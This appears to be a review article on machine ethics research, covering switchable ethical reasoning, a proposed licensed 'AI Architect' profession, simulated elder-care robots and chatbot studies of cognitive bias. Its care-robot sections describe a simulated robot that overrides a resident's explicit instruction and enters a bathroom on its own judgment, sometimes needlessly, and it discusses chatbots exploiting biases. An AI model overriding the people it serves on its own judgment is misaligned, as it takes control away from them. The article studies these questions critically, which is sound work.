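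Nallur argues that a machine should have several ways of reasoning and be able to switch between them. Designers could then replace an outdated method without rebuilding everything around it, and the machine could break a rule when following it would be plainly wrong. When principles conflict, it would choose the one the people affected prefer. In his example, a robot lets relatives visit an elderly patient by video. A caregiver may need to see the patient, who expects privacy in the bedroom. A rule about duties may then give a different answer from a calculation of benefits.

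He admits that this method is fallible and that a machine able to set aside one principle could set aside all of them. It is also unclear what the robot should do when the people affected disagree, as a resident and a worried daughter might about the camera. Nallur reports that medical experts and carers say measurable facts about the case determine which value comes first, but he has no general procedure for turning those facts into a decision.

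The most visible disagreement is about whether artificial moral agents already exist. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say they do, and present this as a theorem because their definitions imply that any machine capable of the four steps is a moral agent. Nallur and Dennis accept the reasoning but doubt that the definitions capture what most people mean by the term. The dispute over the first step, choosing an ethical theory, matters more in practice. Nallur objects to making this choice at the outset, because real problems usually involve several principles and people waver between them when faced with actual harm. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that the main theories contradict one another, and say they have no finished solution.

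All four agree that designers can formalise enough ethical reasoning for many applications, and that most current systems whose decisions have ethical consequences should use formal methods. They also want testing, consultation and monitoring after release, and say that humans must not hand their moral responsibility to machines. The most widely used AI systems, however, depend on training and testing instead of formal proof.

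### Whether to build ethical machines at all

The joint paper does not address whether building moral machines is a good idea. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2018), Stephen Cave and colleagues had warned that an ethical machine could fail, fall into the wrong hands or impose one set of values on everyone, that people might come to owe it moral consideration, and that relying on it could weaken their own moral judgement.

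Neither Nallur's survey nor the joint paper cites them, but both contain partial replies. His warning about typing errors supports the first concern. His preference for consulting the people affected partly answers the second, although the designer still decides whom to consult. The statement about human responsibility addresses the last concern only in principle, because a carer used to a robot making good decisions may stop questioning them. He argues for machine ethics on the grounds that machines already make decisions that affect people, often too fast for a human to approve each one. That is a good reason to constrain machines, but it doesn't show that they need ethical reasoning. In some cases a simpler machine with less autonomy might be safer.

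### A licensed profession for AI

Labhaoise Ní Fhaoláin researches how to hold a particular person accountable for what a machine does. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in its profile *Labhaoise Ni Fhaolain* that she practised as a solicitor in Dublin and London, and has worked with Ireland's standards authority and the Council of Europe's committee on AI. Her main co-author besides Nallur is Andrew Hines, a computer scientist at UCD.

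In *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, a paper for the second UCD workshop, Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) suggested a regulated profession of "AI Architect". They pointed out that a software engineer who objects to an employer's unethical practices has few options. A licensed professional whose certificate the company needed would be in a stronger position to refuse.

That December, *Assessing the Appetite for Trustworthiness and the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ní Fhaoláin, Hines and Nallur, 2020) looked for common themes in European countries' national AI strategies. The strategies were very similar. Every country expected some kind of regulation, though not every strategy mentioned laws specifically for AI. The team also noticed that the international debate was about regulating AI products, not the people who make them. The EU has since passed its AI Act,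 which mostly places duties on the organisations that supply and use AI systems.

Ní Fhaoláin, Hines and Nallur set out the full proposal in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023). They argue that companies are a poor target for accountability because the law designed them to shield their owners from personal liability. Society handles other dangerous work by licensing individuals. Of 229 regulated professions in Ireland, they found 69 that must carry insurance against claims for professional mistakes, all of them in work that affects people's health, safety or rights. The 69 include letting agents and assessors of buildings' energy efficiency, so it is hard to see why someone who approves a medical AI system should not need insurance too.

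An AI Architect would check the data, sign off certain systems during development and before use, and oversee any major change. These duties would override the employer's instructions, as an in-house solicitor's professional duties do, and the law would protect the architect from dismissal for carrying them out. An architect who failed in these duties could face a disciplinary hearing and lose their licence, while victims could sue for negligence and receive compensation from the insurer.

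The architect would also be responsible for the accuracy of explanations. For example, a bank employee who turned down loans for improper reasons could invent a respectable explanation for what the software had done. Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues expect architects to demand models they can understand, which would encourage companies to build them. This is harder with large language models, which even their developers only partly understand. An architect would have to either refuse to approve them or rely on tests of their behaviour.

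The team acknowledges that companies may resent the cost, and suggests starting with government contracts. It also cites Canada, where "software engineer" is a protected title but regulators have struggled to separate the work from ordinary software development. Licensing AI Architects would raise the same problem. The evidence that licensing would reduce harm is thin, since the paper relies mainly on how long the system has lasted in medicine, law and civil engineering. The paper does propose a reasonable test, comparing projects that led to human rights breaches with similar ones in which an architect had defined tasks.

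The 2023 paper presented the draft AI Act as a natural way to introduce the profession, because the draft required competent people to oversee high-risk systems. Ní Fhaoláin was later one of seven contributors to Farries, Kwarkye and colleagues' *Submission to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment* (2024), a UCD response to a government consultation on how Ireland should apply the finished Act.

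Some American states are moving towards professional checks on AI, though by people outside the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes an Illinois law that from 2028 will require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo yearly audits by qualified professionals, and a California bill that would make AI auditors register with the state by 2029. The Illinois audits cover catastrophic risks, whereas an AI Architect would also be responsible for ordinary harms, such as an unfairly refused loan.

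## Experiments with simulated care robots and with people

In the 2023 joint paper, Nallur argued that a machine should be able to break a rule when following it would be plainly wrong. His doctoral student Rajitha Ramanayake has tried to build such a machine, a simulated robot that looks after elderly people. Another of his students, Stephen Pilli, runs experiments with people to measure how a conversation with a chatbot affects their decisions.

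### Dilemmas for care robots

In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) found no evidence that any care robot on the market could reason about ethics. They describe no systematic search, so this is an impression of the market at the time. They guessed that manufacturers had no agreed standard to aim for. To provide one, they wrote seven ethical challenges, called "whetstones", drawing on published research and informal conversations with care workers, elderly patients and families.

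Three of the scenarios involve a robot that carries video calls. In one, a caller steers it into the room of a bedridden patient who doesn't want to be seen. In two other scenarios, privacy conflicts with wellbeing. In one of these, a resident has refused close-up filming at night, and the robot can't tell from across the room whether the sleeping resident is moving. In the last two, autonomy conflicts with wellbeing. In one, a resident has told the robot not to follow them into the bathroom and hasn't come out. In the other, a resident hasn't taken their medicine. Ramanayake later simulated these last two scenarios.

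None of the scenarios has a single correct answer. A home that uses video calls for doctors' visits may give the caller priority, while one that uses them for family calls may protect the other residents. Ramanayake and Nallur mainly want manufacturers to choose the robot's behaviour deliberately, so that a home knows what it is getting. They also warn that a robot that handles all seven scenarios isn't necessarily ethical.

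### When the robot may bend a rule

Pro-social rule bending means breaking a rule in a particular case for someone else's benefit, while generally keeping to it, as when a lecturer waives a late penalty for a bereaved student. To find out when people bend rules, Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur gave people a dilemma about Covid-19 vaccines (*Immune Moral Models?*, 2021). Participants could keep the vaccines for a high-risk group, as the rule required, or give a few to social influencers, which might benefit society more. Neither strict rule-following nor adding up the benefits fully explained the answers. The researchers concluded that a machine should bend a rule only when the harm is low and the expected gain is high.

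Ramanayake and Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, built this into a simulated robot that follows a resident around the house and records daily activities, to help identify cognitive problems. It normally follows three rules:

- If the resident tells it not to enter a room, it stays out until the same resident lifts the ban.
- If the resident tells it to move away, it does.
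- It doesn't go to its charger while its battery is above 25%.

The robot also scores each possible action. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, having no instruction scores 0, disobeying scores −0.7 and physically restraining the resident scores −1. For wellbeing, the score falls the longer the resident is out of sight:

Wellbeing = 2 / (1 + eˣ) − 1, where x = h(1 − t)(T − M − S) / 2

T is the time out of sight, M is the average length of a visit to that room, S is the standard deviation of those lengths and h is a health score from 0 to 1. The number of past emergencies, p, determines t, which equals 1 / (1 + eᵖ⁻²). Going to look for the resident has a fixed wellbeing score of 0.7. A third score reflects the robot's battery.

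The robot then looks up the three past cases most similar to the situation, each stored with an expert opinion on what was acceptable. It also has a "character", a set of numbers from 1 to 10 for how much it favours each value. Here wellbeing was 9, and autonomy and availability were each 3. The robot bends a rule only when the expert opinion and its character both support doing so.

### The bathroom dilemma

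In the test scenario, the resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. Visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The robot can stay outside, go in or recharge. Under the standard settings, staying outside scores about 0.29 for wellbeing after 10 minutes, 0 after 15 and −0.29 after 20. Going in scores 0.7 for wellbeing but −0.7 for autonomy.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared the robot with one that always follows the rules and with a "utilitarian" one that combines the scores and picks the best total. Steps in the table are numbered from the start of the simulation, and each lasts 30 seconds.

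| Situation | Rules only | Utilitarian | Rule bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| Resident comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| Resident has had three emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

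Bending the rule clearly helps if the resident has collapsed, because the rule-bending robot goes in after about 15 minutes while the rule-following one waits outside indefinitely. But the rule-bending robot also goes in when the resident is merely slow. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that this violates the resident's autonomy for no gain, and attribute it mainly to the robot's inability to see inside.

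The utilitarian robot waits more than two hours, but the delay depends more on the chosen numbers than on utilitarianism. Obeying scores 1.7 more than disobeying, and the wellbeing advantage of going in can never exceed 1.7, so the total score for going in can at most equal the score for obeying. If disobeying scored −0.6 instead of −0.7, the robot would go in after about 40 minutes.

The case with past emergencies is also odd. The rule-bending robot enters about five minutes after the resident, well before an average visit ends. But at that point the formula gives this resident a higher wellbeing score than someone with no such history, because past emergencies make the curve steeper on both sides of the 15-minute mark. The early entry must therefore come from the expert cases. A robot that entered this early on every visit would leave the resident with no real power to keep it out.

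Ramanayake and Nallur say in the abstract that rule bending upholds autonomy better without sacrificing the resident's good. In the bathroom cases, however, rule bending differs from rule-following only by overriding the resident's instruction. The 2022 paper had suggested alerting a care worker as an option, but the robot here cannot do that or call through the door, either of which would probably be better than going in.

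### Tuning a robot's character

Care homes differ in how much risk they will accept for the sake of residents' independence. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) therefore let each home set the robot's character in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. They took the idea from virtue ethics, which judges the character behind an action and holds that people learn to act well by watching good examples. The robot's examples are the expert cases, which this time came from a practitioner with over ten years' experience in care homes.

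The new robot reminds a resident to take medicine. If the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the dose, a rule requires the robot to alert a care worker. The robot can also remind the resident again or simply record the missed dose.

A home sets how strongly the robot favours autonomy and wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. With a stronger preference, a smaller benefit can justify bending a rule. An action meant to protect wellbeing needs a wellbeing score of 0.7 if the wellbeing preference is 3, but only 0.1 if it is 9. The action also mustn't harm the other value too much. An autonomy preference of 3 allows autonomy scores down to −0.7, and a preference of 4 down to −0.6. If the bathroom robot used the same formula, its autonomy preference of 3 was just low enough for it to enter, and at 4 it would have stayed outside however long the resident was gone.

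Ramanayake and Nallur tested robots with four different characters on three kinds of medicine: a painkiller, blood pressure tablets and insulin. The resident had already missed either two doses or none, and kept putting off or acknowledging the reminders without taking the medicine. All four robots alerted a care worker at the first broken promise when the medicine was insulin, or when the resident had already missed two doses of blood pressure tablets. They differed over the painkiller. If the resident had missed no earlier doses, the robot that favoured autonomy and accepted risk gave two more reminders and then recorded the missed dose. A robot that favoured autonomy just as much but was cautious kept reminding the resident, and one that favoured wellbeing alerted a care worker after the second broken promise.

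Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, for a robot with a moderate character that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller. The second ethicist also criticised the two most autonomy-focused robots for alerting a care worker about the blood pressure tablets, and expected them to follow their character even against expert opinion. Ramanayake and Nallur had designed the expert cases to prevent robots from doing this, as a safeguard against extreme behaviour.

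The ethicists had to take each robot's character, rules and expert advice into account, so they were partly judging whether it behaved consistently. In the blood pressure case that the second ethicist criticised, all four robots did the same thing and the result for the resident would have been the same, but that ethicist's ratings ranged from 3 to 5.

Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that some combinations of behaviour are impossible to set. For example, no character makes the robot alert a care worker immediately about a painkiller but wait longer about blood pressure tablets. They also say that they deliberately simplified the robot and do not intend it for real use.

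### From simulation to real residents

A simulation is a good way to check whether a robot's program does what its designers intended. They can repeat a case while changing one setting, or stage a collapse in the bathroom without endangering anyone. The needless intrusion was discovered this way. But the designers also chose the scores, the available actions and the resident's behaviour, so the simulation can't show that −0.7 is the right penalty for ignoring someone's wishes. It also leaves out most of the mistakes a real robot would make, such as failing to notice that a resident has swallowed a tablet.

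Two ethicists can point out problems the designers missed, but they are too few to show what ethicists in general think, and they can't speak for residents. They gave the same rating in only half of the 24 comparisons. The expert cases have a similar weakness because they rely on a single practitioner, and another might judge them differently.

In undated slides titled *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, Ramanayake and Nallur report a later study that did include care workers and older adults. In this "Wizard of Oz" study, a person secretly controlled the robot. Trust rose significantly more, on average, for robots that could bend rules. Participants liked the robots' explanations, but these had less effect on trust. Higher trust is only desirable if the robot is trustworthy. The slides also don't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it's hard to say how strong the evidence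 is.

The slides also describe a video-call robot with seven characters, and tests of whether the robots could handle unfamiliar situations. The robots improved as the store of expert cases grew, but they had limited ability to apply cases from one dilemma to another. A care home would therefore probably need to collect new expert opinions for each task. Ramanayake does not appear to have published a thesis yet.

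### Measuring bias through conversation

In *Exploring Conversational Agents as an Effective Tool for Measuring Cognitive Biases*, Pilli (2023) asked whether a chatbot could detect cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in how people judge and decide. Pilli is the only author and thanks Nallur as supervisor.

The chatbot helped people plan a trip over ten turns, offering two options at a time. The experiment tested for framing, where the wording of an option affects the choice, and for loss aversion, where people care more about avoiding a loss than making an equal gain. For instance, the chatbot told one group that Brussels "offers spectacular natural views" but that flying there would produce more carbon than flying to Malaga. A control group got only plain facts, such as the cities' areas. Pilli recruited 100 people for each group through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace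 for small tasks.

Both biases were statistically significant, with effect sizes of 0.109 for framing and 0.205 for loss aversion. The evidence became stronger as the conversation went on, which supports asking several questions instead of one. But someone who picks Brussels may care more about views than carbon, so the test detects an effect across a group more reliably than a bias in one person.

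### Does a demanding conversation make bias worse?

In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) studied status quo bias, the tendency to stick with an existing arrangement. They recruited 756 people, mostly in the UK. Before the decision, some answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others also used arithmetic to compare properties, artists or similar options and had to remember the results.

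Each participant then made one of three decisions taken from a 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser: how to divide a road safety budget, which investment to hold or which college job to take. The chatbot presented either one option or neither as the current arrangement.

The bias was statistically significant only for the budget. After the simple conversation, 39% chose to spend 60% on car safety and 40% on highways when that was the existing split, compared with 10% when the existing split was 50–50. After the complex conversation, the figures were 54% and 17%. Pilli and Nallur measured the effect with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions and is conventionally considered small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. With the complex conversation, h rose from 0.72 to 0.80 for the budget, from −0.06 to 0.24 for the investment and from 0.20 to 0.25 for the job. All three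 changes are in the expected direction but small relative to the uncertainty. The complex conversation was also longer, so tiredness or boredom could have affected the choices.

A larger study didn't confirm the pattern for status quo bias. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, analysed data from 1,648 people, 1,100 of whom faced the same three choices. The status quo studies share a preregistration, so their samples may overlap. The other 548 people faced framing problems. In one, 100 people are trapped in a tunnel, and the chatbot describes the same rescue plan as either saving 25 people or letting 75 die. The others involved restaurants described by distance or travel time, and a trip by car or public transport with or without an environmental message.

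The table gives Cohen's h for the participants and for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that had to predict their choices.

| Problem | People, simple chat | People, complex chat | GPT-4.1, simple chat | GPT-4.1, complex chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Restaurant | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Car or public transport | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| Budget | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.89 |
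| Investment | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| College job | 0.46 | 0.58 | 2.78 | 2.77 |

A mentally demanding conversation made framing effects much stronger in the tunnel and transport problems but had no significant effect on status quo bias.

### Can language models predict biased choices?

For each participant, the models received basic personal details and the conversation up to the decision, then had to choose as that person would. Besides GPT-4.1, Pilli and Nallur tested its smaller version, two GPT-5 models and three open models. They tried three sets of instructions, ranging from simply telling the model it was a participant to telling it to be highly susceptible to bias.

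With the plain instruction, GPT-4.1 matched people on whether a bias was present in 9 of the 12 combinations of problem and conversation, while GPT-5 matched them in only 4. But GPT-4.1 greatly exaggerated most of the biases it reproduced. This was probably partly because the researchers had set the models to always give their most likely answer, which can turn a slight leaning into a near-unanimous choice. When told to be biased, GPT-4.1 showed bias in 11 of the 12 combinations, including 5 where people had shown no significant bias.

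The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the models reproduced the effect of a demanding conversation on bias. GPT-4.1 came close only when told to be biased, and even then the correlation of 0.77 across six problems wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Predicting individuals was harder still. Across the framing problems, GPT-4.1 was right 48% to 63% of the time, when a coin toss would give 50%. It did better on the investment (76%) and the budget (72%), but not on the college job (53%). *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports the 1,100 status quo participants separately. By its counts, a program that always named the most popular option would have been right about 76% of the time for the investment, 73% for the budget and 60% for the job, and GPT-4.1 did no better than that on any of them.

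In another test, the predictions were almost as good when the researchers replaced participants' replies with random text. Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models had learned what people tend to do, but not what a particular person would do. They also note that these well-known problems may have been in the models' training data, so a correct result doesn't necessarily mean that the models simulate human thinking. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may perform differently.

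### Why bias matters for nudging

Pilli and Nallur point out that there is no neutral way to present a choice, since even an order chosen without thought influences people, and this raises questions about users' autonomy. A chatbot that recognised when someone was likely to be biased could present the options more clearly, for example in healthcare or public services. The same ability could help a company exploit that person, possibly without using explicit personal data.

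The last concern goes beyond what the experiments showed, since the models made little use of what individuals wrote. But a company can profit from a bias that most of its customers share without understanding each customer. Pilli and Nallur give the example of Square, a payment app that increased tips by making customers actively choose "no tipping". They also warn designers that a demanding conversation might strengthen a bias and turn a nudge into unintended manipulation. The 2026 results make this warning more relevant to framing than to defaults. The warning applies directly to P7008, the standard on nudging that Nallur is helping to write.

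Ramanayake's experiments test a machine's choices against values that people have set for it, while Pilli's measure how a machine's conversation affects people's choices. Random assignment lets Pilli identify what caused a difference in those choices, but it can't show whether the chatbot should have caused it. Ramanayake's robots have an explicit standard of good behaviour, but the simulated resident reacts to every reminder the same way, so the simulation can't show whether another reminder helps a forgetful person or wears down a reluctant one. Ramanayake and Nallur assumed that each follow-up reduces the autonomy score by 0.1. An experiment like Pilli's could test that assumption by giving people different numbers of reminders, then asking those who gave in whether they felt helped or pressured.
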